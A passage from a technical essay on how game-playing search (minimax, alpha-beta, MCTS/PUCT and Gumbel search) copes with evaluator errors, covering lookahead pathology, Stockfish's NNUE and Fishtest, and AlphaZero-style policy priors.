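The mistake persists only if the evaluator also overrates the position after the refutation. If it gave that position 76 instead of 15, B would be worth 74 and White would play it. When Black has several refutations, the evaluator must overrate the position after every one. If it overrates each position 10% of the time, independently, the mistake persists 10% of the time when there is one refutation and 0.1% of the time when there are three.

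Black's choice removes overestimates of White's position but lets underestimates through. If the evaluator wrongly gave 10 to one of the replies to A, White would reject a good move. On White's turns the effect reverses, and overestimates get through.

An error that changes every move's score equally doesn't affect which move is chosen. If the evaluator adds 20 to all the scores in the table, A scores 72 and B scores 35, so White still plays A. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes experiments on the king and rook against king ending in which a deeper search could make the scores less accurate but the choice of move more accurate. The search shifted the scores of competing moves by similar amounts, so their order stayed the same.

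Monte Carlo tree search reaches the same result more gradually. The search visits B because of its score of 80, and those visits uncover the refutation. Suppose that after ten visits to B, one has scored 80, two have gone to the weaker replies, and seven have gone through the refutation and scored 15 each. B's average is then about 34, and the search switches to A.

### Overrated moves in chess endings

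Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design, with exact tables for chess endings of three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it changed the true result. Across about 20.7 million positions, a strong network's first choices without search included about 47,600 mistakes, compared with 714 when the program used a search of 400 visits per move. A much weaker network made 2.06 million mistakes without search and about 172,000 with it. Search removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes and 92% of the weak network's.

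These endings are unusually favourable to search because checkmate is often close. With 400 visits, the remaining mistakes in queen against rook all occurred where the win or loss was many moves away. Larger searches usually reduced the error rate further, but in winning positions with king and pawn against king and rook, it rose from 3.3 to 4.9 per 100,000 between 800 and 1,600 visits.

Haque and colleagues also followed individual mistakes through the search. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws, but the network scored the drawing move at 0.91 and the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. The drawing move kept the highest average for 6,000 visits, and the program did not switch to a winning move until about 12,000. Part of the delay is probably because the program plays the most visited move, so the better move still has to catch up in visits after its average becomes the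 highest.

In another position, the network's first choice without search was a winning pawn move, but with searches of up to 1,600 visits the program chose a king move that only drew. With 2,700 visits or more, its tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and it chose the pawn move again.

### Exact values in the tree

Some scores in a search tree contain no error, because the rules determine the result wherever a line reaches the end of the game. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version of Stockfish as also using an endgame table, a database of perfect play that covers every position with up to six pieces and some with seven.

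If a Black reply leads to checkmate, White's previous move loses, however highly the evaluator rates White's position after the other replies. *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) describes a technique called completion that carries such exact results up the tree. It marks a position as resolved if one move leads to a proven win, or if every move leads to a resolved position. The program then plays proven wins and avoids proven losses before it compares estimates.

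### Averaging against minimax

Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging makes AlphaZero less sensitive to its network's errors because they tend to cancel over a large part of the tree, whereas minimax carries the largest errors to the top. If 100 positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1 point. Minimax instead passes up the score of a single position, selected because that score is extreme.

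But averaging cancels only errors that differ from position to position. If the evaluator overrates every position after a certain move by 10 points, the average evaluation is also 10 points too high.

Silver and colleagues did not test their explanation by running both kinds of search over the same network. Averaging isn't essential, since HiraBot and Stockfish use alpha-beta search successfully with neural evaluators. According to Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, Athénan, which uses minimax with evaluators trained by self-play, has won 57 gold medals at the Computer Olympiad and outperforms AlphaZero in many games.

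Averaging can also overrate a move that a single reply refutes. Suppose Black has 30 replies, of which one wins at once and the others score 80 for White. Minimax gives White's move a value of 0, but a plain average gives it 77. As MCTS directs more visits to the refutation, its average falls, reaching 8 when 90% of the visits go there. The search may run out of time before it finds the refutation.

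Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call such cases shallow traps. A position is a level-k trap if the opponent is to move and can force a win within k plies. They examined 200 grandmaster games at several points and found that after 47 plies, the player to move had at least one move into a shallow trap in about 12% of the positions. They expected such traps to be very rare in Go, where territory usually decides the game, but did not measure this.

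Ramanujan and colleagues then tested UCT, an earlier form of MCTS that has no policy prior. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, UCT scored a move into a level-5 trap at −0.066, when the correct value was −1, and the move it rated best at −0.056. They also started UCT from inside the traps and let it examine ten times as many positions as minimax needed to prove the loss. It soon identified the level-3 trap, but its score for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15, and it missed the level-7 trap in several runs. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven plies ahead, beyond the point where the opponent could already have won.

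*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same researchers, notes that attempts to repeat UCT's Go success in chess had failed. AlphaZero later succeeded in chess while still averaging position values, so shallow traps do not rule out averaging. Its network can recognise many losing positions before the search proves them lost, and its policy prior can direct the search to the refutation early.

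### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Around 1980, two researchers, Beal and Nau, independently discovered lookahead pathology, in which a deeper search leads to worse decisions. Zuckerman and colleagues explain how it can arise with an evaluator that calls each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Suppose a player has two moves and looks one ply ahead:

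- If both moves win, the search misjudges the position only when the evaluator gets both results wrong, which happens 1% of the time.
- If one move wins and the other loses, the search misjudges the position when the evaluator gets the winning move wrong and the losing move right. The chance is 9%.
- If both moves lose, a single mistake makes the position look won. The chance is 19%.

Only the position with no winning move becomes harder to judge, because the search picks whichever bad move the evaluator overrates. Whether the error survives further up the tree depends on how many refutations the opponent has. The next table repeats the calculation for two artificial games with three moves in every position. A player with a winning position has one move that keeps the win in the unforgiving game and two in the forgiving game.

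| Plies searched | Unforgiving game: won positions misjudged | Unforgiving game: lost positions misjudged | Forgiving game: won positions misjudged | Forgiving game: lost positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 22% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 41% | 35% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 61% | 32% | 1.4% | 0.001% |

The same evaluator and search produce opposite results in the two games. In the forgiving game, a losing move that the evaluator overrates usually has a second refutation that it scores correctly. In the unforgiving game, scoring one reply wrongly is enough to make the search miss the refutation.

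Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found that searching deeper could make play worse in board splitting, a game devised by Judea Pearl. Players take turns cutting a board of random ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, until a single square remains and decides the winner. The evaluator counts the remaining ones. With 15 moves to go and a choice between a winning and a losing move, a player looking one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time. Looking 13 moves ahead reduced this to 50.1%, about the same as chance. Looking 14 moves ahead gave perfect play because the search could then determine the outcome.

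The deeper searches chose worse moves even though the evaluator was more accurate near the end of the game. With three moves to go, the same one-move search was right 94.7% of the time, so the deeper searches relied on much better scores.

Nau then filled the board differently. He gave each branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random, and made each final square a one if the values along its path added up to more than zero. Positions that shared most of their history now tended to have similar values, as they do in chess. With 14 moves to go, looking 12 moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 87.7% to 98.1%.

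Luštrek, Gams and Bratko explain in *Zakaj preiskovati globlje?* that similar neighbours help because their scores interact, so the highest or lowest of them has a smaller error than the individual scores. Suppose a move leads to ten equally good positions whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is too high by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. If a competing move also leads to ten equally good positions, its score is inflated by the same average amount, and the comparison becomes more reliable. If it leads to two such positions, its average inflation is only 0.56, and the search will unfairly favour the move with more options.

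Pearl proposed a different explanation, according to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model*. He doubted that neighbouring positions in real games were similar enough, and pointed instead to blunders that end the game early and so give the search some reliable scores. An experiment in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* supports him, because minimax behaved pathologically when its evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels. But in *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko conclude from the king and rook against king ending that similar neighbours and frequent blunders do not fully account for minimax's success.

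*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combined several of these ideas in simulations and tests on real games. Pathology was most likely when players had many moves, neighbouring positions had dissimilar values, and the evaluator used few distinct scores. An evaluator with few scores leaves many moves tied, so the program often has to choose at random.

Zuckerman and colleagues report that deeper search helped overall in the two chess endings from these tests, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological. A modified version of the African board game kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves. Deeper search can therefore improve play overall while making it worse in many positions.

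### Critical win-loss games

Those studies concerned minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether UCT could also get worse with more search, and invented a family of games to find out. Their program grows each game tree from the top and assigns every position its true value, a win or a loss, as follows:

- If the player to move has a lost position, every move leads to a position that is lost for that player.
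- If the player to move has a won position, the program picks one move at random and makes it a winning move. Each of the other moves loses with probability γ, called the critical rate, and otherwise also wins.

At γ = 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, while at γ = 1 only one does, as in the unforgiving game above. The program has the true value of each position as soon as it creates that position, so it needs to build only the parts of the tree that the search visits, and the games can be extremely large.

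Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at γ = 1, UCT can behave pathologically even with a perfect evaluator. At each position, UCT chooses the move with the highest value of

average score + c √(log n / m),

where n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of visits to the move, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. Their Theorem 1 states that pathology occurs when c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of N positions. Such a large c forces the search to ignore the scores and expand the tree evenly, one level after another.

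Averaging then loses the information the evaluator provides. Suppose γ = 1 and every position has two moves. One ply after a correct move, all positions are still won for the player who made it, compared with half after a wrong move. After two plies, the shares are 50% and 25%, and after six they are 34.4% and 32.8%. The difference halves with every ply, and an evenly grown tree contains mostly deep positions, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal. With a perfect evaluator, minimax would still find the right answer at any depth.

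The theorem alone has little bearing on practical programs. For a search of 10,000 positions, it requires c to be about 233,000, while Ramanujan and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best in their chess tests. But Nguyen and Ramanujan also found pathology in experiments with much lower values of c. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most of them 50 plies deep. The code published with the paper, *mcts lp*, sets the number of moves per position to 2, 5 or 8. To imitate a real evaluator, they drew scores at random from those that Stockfish gives to winning and losing chess positions. They then compared how often UCT chose a winning move after 10 visits and after up to 100,000.

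At a critical rate of γ = 1, more search eventually reduced accuracy at every setting tested. At γ = 0.9, this loss of accuracy was clearest when each position had many moves and the search explored widely. At γ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search also showed the effect, particularly at γ = 0.7 or more, so replacing averages with minimax does not remove the problem when the evaluator is imperfect.

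### Why chess does not behave like these games

Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated critical rates in real chess. They sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games and used deep Stockfish searches to decide which side was ahead before and after each possible move. The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of the positions. Their artificial games behave pathologically in that range, yet chess programs continue to gain strength from longer searches.

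The estimate ignores draws, which is part of the answer. It counts a move as losing if Stockfish's score changes sign, even if the score falls only from slightly above zero to slightly below. In a level position, one move may keep a tiny advantage while 30 others give the opponent a tiny advantage. The estimated critical rate is then 1, although all of those moves may lead to a draw. In many of the supposedly critical positions, mistakes probably do much less harm than they do in the model.

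The critical rate in chess also changes during a game. In the model it stays fixed, so at γ = 1 a player whose opponent has just blundered must again find the only winning move. A chess player who has just won a queen for nothing can usually win with many different moves. This fits Nguyen and Ramanujan's data, in which most positions later in the game had a critical rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A serious mistake therefore often leads to positions like those in the forgiving game, where the opponent has several refutations and the search is likely to recognise at least one.

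Surrounding positions also provide more information to an evaluator in chess than in the model, where each score depends only on whether that position is won or lost, so a blunder leaves no lasting feature that the evaluator can detect. In chess, a lost queen is still missing in nearly every later position. Real searches also reach more finished games, because a chess search can find checkmates and draws at many depths, whereas the model's trees were so deep that UCT rarely reached the end of one. Finally, the policy prior keeps AlphaZero-style programs from exploring all moves evenly, and at γ = 0.9 pathology was worst when exploration was even. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT's pathology occurs in real domains.

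The similarity between neighbouring positions can also keep search from correcting an error. Zuckerman and colleagues caution that an evaluator that misjudges one position will probably misjudge the positions that follow it too. If a Go network wrongly rates a large group as safe, it may make the same mistake after every reply, in which case neither minimax nor averaging will lower the score.

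## Stockfish: deep alpha-beta search over a small neural evaluator

Stockfish's success suggests that averaging is not the main protection against a network's errors. Stockfish takes the highest and lowest scores instead of averaging them, its evaluator is small, and it examines far more positions than MCTS programs do. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, or over 30 billion a minute. If the evaluator badly overrated one position in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the search would meet about three million such positions a minute. Yet Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs.

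### How NNUE evaluates a position

Plaat recalls that in the early 2010s most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games. Speed mattered especially for alpha-beta programs, and Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that programs with neural evaluators had never matched those with faster, handcrafted evaluators. Stockfish solved this problem in 2020 with NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a design from shogi programmers.

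NNUE is fast because one move changes very little on the board. Each input is a yes-or-no fact about the position, such as whether White's king is on e1 and a Black knight is on f6. The original design has 40,960 inputs for each player (64 king squares × 10 kinds of other piece × 64 squares for that piece), according to *NNUE*, an introduction to the method. At most 30 of them are "yes" at once, because a board never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) counts 41,024 inputs, but 64 of these do nothing and are apparently left over from shogi.

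The first layer of the 2020 network turned each player's inputs into 256 numbers, and the program kept all 512 in memory. When a knight moved, the program subtracted the weights for its old square and added those for its new one. This took about 1,000 additions and subtractions, compared with up to 15,000 for recalculating all 512 numbers. The program had to recalculate a player's 256 numbers from scratch only when that player's king moved, because every input on that side included the king's square.

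Based on the layer sizes in *Stockfish NNUE*, the remaining layers had only 17,440 weights in total, compared with about 10.5 million in the first layer. The program did the arithmetic in 8-bit and 16-bit integers, which an ordinary processor can handle many at a time. Integers also keep the running totals exact, so rounding errors do not build up over many updates.

Stockfish's developers have redesigned the network many times since. Version 16.1 removed the last of the handcrafted evaluator and added a second, smaller network. Version 18 gave the main network inputs for threatened pieces. In version 19, released in September 2026, the developers added inputs for pairs of pawns and dropped the smaller network, which had misjudged some positions. They also began simulating integer rounding during training so that the network learns to allow for it.

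### Quiescence search

A fixed depth limit would make it easy for Stockfish's search to exploit its evaluator. Suppose White's queen takes a defended pawn on the last move before the limit. An evaluator that counts material scores White as a pawn ahead, although Black is about to take the queen. Minimax would favor lines that end like this because the evaluator overrates them. Programmers call this the horizon problem.

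The usual remedy is quiescence search, which keeps going past the limit until the position is quiet, as the University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* explains. Stockfish's version looks only at forcing moves. According to the *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, it starts with captures, promotions and checks, then drops the checks, and after several more plies considers only recaptures on the square of the previous move.

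At each step, the player to move may also stop and accept the evaluator's score, an option called standing pat. In the example, Black can stand pat a pawn down or take the queen and end up eight points of material ahead. Black takes the queen, so the value of White's capture falls from +1 to −8, and White looks for another move.

Standing pat assumes that some legal move is at least as good as the current score, an assumption the Chess Programming Wiki describes as usually safe. But if the evaluator overrates a quiet position, a player can always stand pat there, and quiescence search will pass the inflated score up the tree. Quiescence search can also miss a refutation that is not a capture. It protects Stockfish from one very common error, in which the evaluator misses an exchange of pieces, but leaves misjudged quiet positions to the main search and the network.

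### Training on the results of search

Stockfish's network learns from scores that already include some look-ahead. In 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* described training the new network on search scores. If White can win a rook with a three-move combination, the search score for the starting position includes the rook, and the network learns to recognise such positions without calculating. Developers can also mix in the result of the game, which lowers the target when the search scored a position highly but the game was lost.

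Later networks also learned from another program, Leela Chess Zero. The Stockfish team began working with Leela's developers before version 14, and in its notes for version 17 it called Leela's open data essential. The team trained the version 18 networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and the version 19 networks on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

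In effect, a small, fast network learns to imitate Leela's much larger one, which would be far too slow to score hundreds of millions of positions a second. This should reduce the small network's errors, but the network may also learn Leela's misjudgements. Some of Stockfish's current accuracy therefore comes from a program that learned through MCTS.

### Correcting scores during the search

Stockfish searches to a depth of one, then two, then three, and so on, a procedure called iterative deepening. It stores what it finds in a large table and tries the most promising moves first in the next round. If a shallow search favors a move that leads to an overrated position, a deeper one may refute that move a moment later. The *Comprehensive Guide* calls the search self-correcting for this reason.

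Good move ordering also lets the program skip most of the tree. The guide puts the effective number of moves per position at between 1.35 and 1.7, compared with about 36 legal moves. At 1.5, 30 billion positions are enough for about 60 rounds. With 36 moves per position, plain minimax would not get seven plies deep, and alpha-beta in its best case would reach about 13. (Rounds are only a rough guide to real depth, because Stockfish's *General terms* notes that the program searches some lines much further than others.)

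Much of this skipping relies on the evaluator. In futility pruning, the program skips a quiet move if the score is so low that the move is unlikely to rescue the position. The *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* estimates that this is right about 94 to 95% of the time, and says that the developers extended it to greater depths as the network improved. An evaluation error can therefore make the program skip the best move as well as overrate a bad one. But futility pruning applies only within a certain distance of the end of a line, so the program usually examines the skipped move once it searches deeper.

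Stockfish also uses its searches to adjust the network's scores. NextChessMove's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* records the change that added this feature, which came from another engine, Caissa. For each arrangement of pawns, the program tracks how far search results differ from the evaluator's scores, giving deeper searches more weight. If the network repeatedly rates White's advantage in a certain locked pawn structure higher than the searches do, the program lowers the network's score the next time that structure appears.

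The first version could shift a score by at most 32 of the program's internal units, well under the value of a pawn, and added only about 1 or 2 Elo in the tests. The developers have since refined the method, and the Stockfish team credits it and other search changes with better handling of stalemates and fortresses (positions that a weaker side can hold indefinitely). But the program learns corrections from differences between the search result and the original score. If the network overrates a position and everything that follows from it, the two agree and the program changes nothing.

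Endgame tables don't have this limitation because they contain true results. According to the guide, Stockfish stores these results with an inflated depth so that ordinary estimates are less likely to overwrite them.

### Fishtest

None of these techniques guarantees that search and evaluator will work well together, so Stockfish's developers test each proposed change with Fishtest. This system plays the new version against an older one and accepts or rejects the change based on the results. According to *Stockfish (chess)*, Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games and used over 20,200 years of processor time by June 2026.

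Fishtest plays games until the results favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough, for example that a change gains nothing or that it gains about one Elo point. After each batch of games, it calculates how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other, and it stops when this ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction. This threshold gives a 5% chance of accepting a change that does nothing. Tests of clear improvements and clear failures finish quickly, while tests of small effects take far longer.

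The correction history had to pass two such tests. In the first, each program had 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. The new version won 32,757 games, lost 32,299 and drew 63,616, a gain of about 1.2 Elo. The second test allowed six times as much time and required a slightly larger improvement. The new version won 24,626 games, lost 24,178 and drew 48,618, a gain of about 1.6 Elo. A worthless change would pass both tests at most once in 400 attempts, and a harmful one even less often.

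The network has to win games too. If a new network is more accurate on average but overrates a few positions that the search keeps finding, it will lose games on Fishtest and the developers will reject it. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that in August 2026 the developers adopted a slightly slower network because its better evaluations outweighed its lower speed in very long games. If longer searches mainly exploited the evaluator, the new network's flaws should have hurt it most in those games.

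This process has fitted the search closely to the evaluator. The guide describes a pruning rule that seems to use the wrong score limits, but the developers keep them because correcting them made the program weaker. Such details make it hard to attribute Stockfish's strength to any single safeguard.

Fishtest is itself a search for whatever scores highest, and some useless changes surely pass by luck, but its scores come from real games. As in any match between related programs, the two versions may share an error that neither exploits, so matches against other engines are a useful check.

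### Results since 2020

The best evidence about minimax and neural evaluators is Stockfish's switch from a handcrafted evaluator to a neural network. *Stockfish NNUE* reports a gain of about 100 Elo from the switch, even though the handcrafted evaluator was slightly faster. Version 12, the first release with the network, reportedly won ten times as many game pairs as it lost. (A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.) This was before the work with Leela's developers produced results, so Leela's data cannot explain the improvement.

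The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 46 Elo for version 18, released in January 2026. Version 19, released about seven months later, gained up to another 44 Elo and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost. Both gains come from changes to the search as well as the network, so they are weaker evidence about the evaluator than the switch in 2020.

Leela offers a comparison with a program that averages. It beat Stockfish in the TCEC finals of seasons 15 and 17, when Stockfish still had its handcrafted evaluator. Stockfish has won the other eleven finals between them, each of 100 games, with these results from Chessdom:

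| TCEC season | Stockfish's evaluator | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Handcrafted | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5 |
| 18 (2020) | Handcrafted | 23 | 61 | 16 | 53.5 |
| 19 (2020) | NNUE | 18 | 73 | 9 | 54.5 |
| 20 (2020–21) | NNUE | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
| 21 (2021) | NNUE | 19 | 74 | 7 | 56 |
| 23 (2022) | NNUE | 27 | 63 | 10 | 58.5 |
| 24 (2023) | NNUE | 20 | 64 | 16 | 52 |
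| 25 (2023) | NNUE | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52 |
| 26 (2024) | NNUE | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57 |
| 27 (2024–25) | NNUE | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| 28 (2025) | NNUE | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |

Over the nine finals with NNUE, Stockfish won 227 games, drew 544 and lost 129, a score of 55.4% or a lead of about 38 Elo. One of the 2025 wins came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025).

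Leela missed the 2026 final after finishing third in the qualifying league behind Stockfish and Reckless, a newer engine that also combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE evaluator. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41 in the final. Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the league, but Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, gives this little weight because the two engines played so few games. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela won that shorter event by a point, after drawing its match with Stockfish, which dropped points against weaker opponents.

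These matches alone cannot show that a neural evaluator suits minimax, because Stockfish was already competitive with a handcrafted one. The Stockfish team estimated that version 11 was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. Stockfish beat Leela in the TCEC final of mid-2020, though Leela had won 106–94 in another championship earlier that year. The matches also compare whole systems. Leela runs a large network on graphics processors, while Stockfish runs a small one on ordinary processors, and there is no agreed way to equalize the hardware.

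Silver and colleagues' 2017 argument that minimax would bring out the worst of a network's errors has therefore turned out to be a poor prediction. The harm may still be real, and quiescence search and Fishtest may help because they reduce it. But it was too small to cancel the benefit of a more accurate evaluator, even in a search of billions of positions. Slow evaluation was probably the greater obstacle for earlier neural programs, and NNUE removed it.

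Stockfish's record doesn't show that alpha-beta search is better than MCTS with the same network. Leela's network is too slow for Stockfish's kind of search, and Stockfish's network outputs only a value, with no policy prior to guide an AlphaZero-style search.

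## How the policy prior limits which moves are searched

An AlphaZero-style program evaluates far fewer positions than Stockfish, and its policy prior largely determines which ones. This should make it harder for the search to exploit the evaluator, because a search that examines fewer moves reaches fewer overrated positions. But the prior comes from the same network as the values and has errors of its own, so it can also keep good moves out of the search.

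### PUCT with 800 visits

At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average evaluation below the move so far, P is its prior, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. On the opponent's turns, as Wang and colleagues set it out, KataGo subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest result, since low values are good for the opponent.

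Suppose a position has three legal moves, scores run from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and c is 1. Unvisited moves start with a Q of 0, and ties go to the move with the higher prior.

| Move | Prior | Score on every visit | Visits after 618 in total | After 800 | After 1,219 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main move | 0.6 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Second move | 0.399 | −0.5 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Odd move | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | 182 | 601 |

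The first visit goes to the main move. The second visit goes to the second move, whose bonus is now 0.399, compared with 0.3 for the main move. The second move scores −0.5 and isn't searched again until the 13th visit.

The program first examines the odd move much later, on visit 619. The odd move and the main move both have a Q of 0, so only their bonuses matter. The bonus is 0.001 × √N for the odd move and 0.6 × √N / (1 + n) for the main move, so the odd move's bonus is larger only once the main move has had 600 visits.

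That visit returns a score of 0.5, which raises the odd move's total to 0.51. The main move's total is 0.02, so the odd move gets every remaining visit. It would take about 250,000 visits for the main move's bonus to make up the difference. The low prior delayed the first visit to the odd move, but it has almost no effect once the move has a high average.

If the 0.5 was a mistake, the search may correct it quickly. Suppose the next visit reaches a strong reply and scores −0.7. The odd move's average then falls to −0.1, and the search returns to the main move after only two visits to the odd one.

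### Moves without any visits

The program has to assign some value to a move it has never examined. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe AlphaZero as starting every such move at 0, which is a draw on this scale. The choice matters a great deal, as the same example shows when the main move's score changes:

| Main move's score | Visits before the search first examines the odd move |
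|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 40 |
| 0 | 618 |
| 0.1 | about 11,200 |
| 0.2 | about 41,200 |

With this rule, the search tries few moves for the side that is ahead and many for the side that is behind, which helps against overrated positions. If the evaluator overrates White's position after a move, the Black replies already searched look bad, the unvisited ones look better by comparison, and the search soon tries them.

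According to its *Releases*, KataGo instead tries new moves more readily when the moves it has already tried have turned out worse than expected, and concentrates on checking those moves when they have turned out better. The developers estimated that this rule and some retuned settings together added 15 to 40 Elo.

### Why the program plays the most visited move

After 800 visits in the first example, the program would play the main move because it has the most visits, although the odd move has a much higher average. (In training, Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero pick moves at random in proportion to their visits.)

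Choosing the move with the highest average would risk the optimizer's curse, because a move with one visit has an average based on a single evaluation. A move can collect hundreds of visits only if its average stays high while the search examines the replies. Choosing by visit count causes a delay like the ones in the chess endings above, and here the odd move overtakes the main move only after 1,219 visits in total.

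### Search as a compromise between value and prior

DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, later showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. If y(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, the search approaches the shares that maximize

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (A + N),

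where A is the number of legal moves. The first term is the average value of the visited moves. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)). It is zero when the shares equal the priors and grows without limit as the share of any move approaches zero.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. Writing n as y × N and dropping the 1 turns the PUCT formula into Q + (c/√N) · P/y. Each visit goes to the move with the highest total, which raises that move's share and so lowers its total. The totals therefore drift towards a common level u, and solving for the share gives

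y = (c/√N) · P / (u − Q).

These shares also maximize the objective, because each move's PUCT total is the slope of the objective with respect to that move's share.

In the example with 800 visits, the formula gives the odd move 94% of the visits, but it received only 23%. Grill and colleagues prove that if the values stay fixed, the actual shares come within (A − 1)/(A + N) of the ideal ones, which would be a quarter of a percentage point here. But the odd move's value changed from 0 to 0.5 on visit 619, and the remaining 181 visits were too few for its share to catch up. Grill and colleagues proposed using the ideal shares directly, since they adjust as soon as a value changes. On the video game Ms. Pacman, this greatly improved a small version of MuZero that searched with 5 visits per move. From about 24 visits upwards, the two methods performed similarly.

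The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the visits, so the prior has less influence in longer searches. To attract as many visits as the main move, the odd move must look better by about 0.12 in a search of 100 visits, 0.04 in one of 800, 0.012 in one of 10,000 and 0.0012 in one of a million. The prior can keep a mildly overrated move from taking over a short search, but it offers almost no such protection at the root of a long one. The prior alone therefore cannot explain why Braun's chess network kept gaining strength up to 100,000 visits.

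The prior still influences which moves are searched deeper in the tree, because even a long search contains many positions that have had only a few visits. At a position with 20 visits, c/√N is 0.22, however many visits the root has had. The search of each new line therefore begins with moves that have a high prior probability.

The same formula keeps the search from abandoning a move completely. In Frankston and Howard's example, two slot machines with equal priors pay +1 or −1, and one wins 60% of the time and the other 40%. The worse machine's share of the visits falls only as 1/√N. With c = 1, it gets about 8% of the first 200 total visits (16 visits) and 1.2% of the first 10,000 (about 120). These later visits can correct an early evaluation that was too low.

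Frankston and Howard also tested a search that allocates visits using only the prior, then uses the values afterwards to calculate the ideal shares at each position. In 64 games of Othello against ordinary search with 256 visits, it lost by an average of 4 discs with the same number of visits and won by an average of 7 with twice as many. The pattern was similar in Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. In these small games, using the values to guide the search helped less than doubling the number of visits, so the prior must have supplied most of the guidance.

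### Gumbel search

With very few visits, search that relies on the prior can make play worse, even if the evaluator is perfect. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the priors earns 0.2 on average. A program that uses two visits to examine the two moves with the highest priors, then plays the better one, always earns 0.

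They remedy this by choosing the candidates partly at random. The program draws a random number g for each move from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior, and examines the moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing moves one at a time in proportion to their priors, without repeats. In the example, the two candidates include the best move 49% of the time.

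The program then plays the candidate with the highest value of

g + log P + σ(Q),

where σ is any increasing function. If the program ignored Q, the winner would simply be a random draw from the prior. Adding σ(Q) can only replace that move with one of equal or higher value, so on average the search cannot do worse than the prior alone.

When evaluations are noisy, the program divides its visits among the candidates by Sequential Halving. With 200 visits and 16 candidates, it divides 50 visits among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and so on until it has compared the last two. Danihelka and colleagues set σ(Q) to (50 + N) × Q, where N is the number of visits to the most visited move, so here too the prior loses influence as N grows. Once N reaches 50, a difference of 0.064 in value outweighs the difference between priors of 0.6 and 0.001, ignoring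 the random term.

This search matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and did much better with few visits. Danihelka and colleagues note that AlphaZero's original rules work well when visits are plentiful. Their guarantee also assumes that the values are correct. It protects against missing a good move that the prior underrates, but if the evaluator overrates a bad move, the random draw may include that move in the comparison.

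### KataGo's additional safeguards

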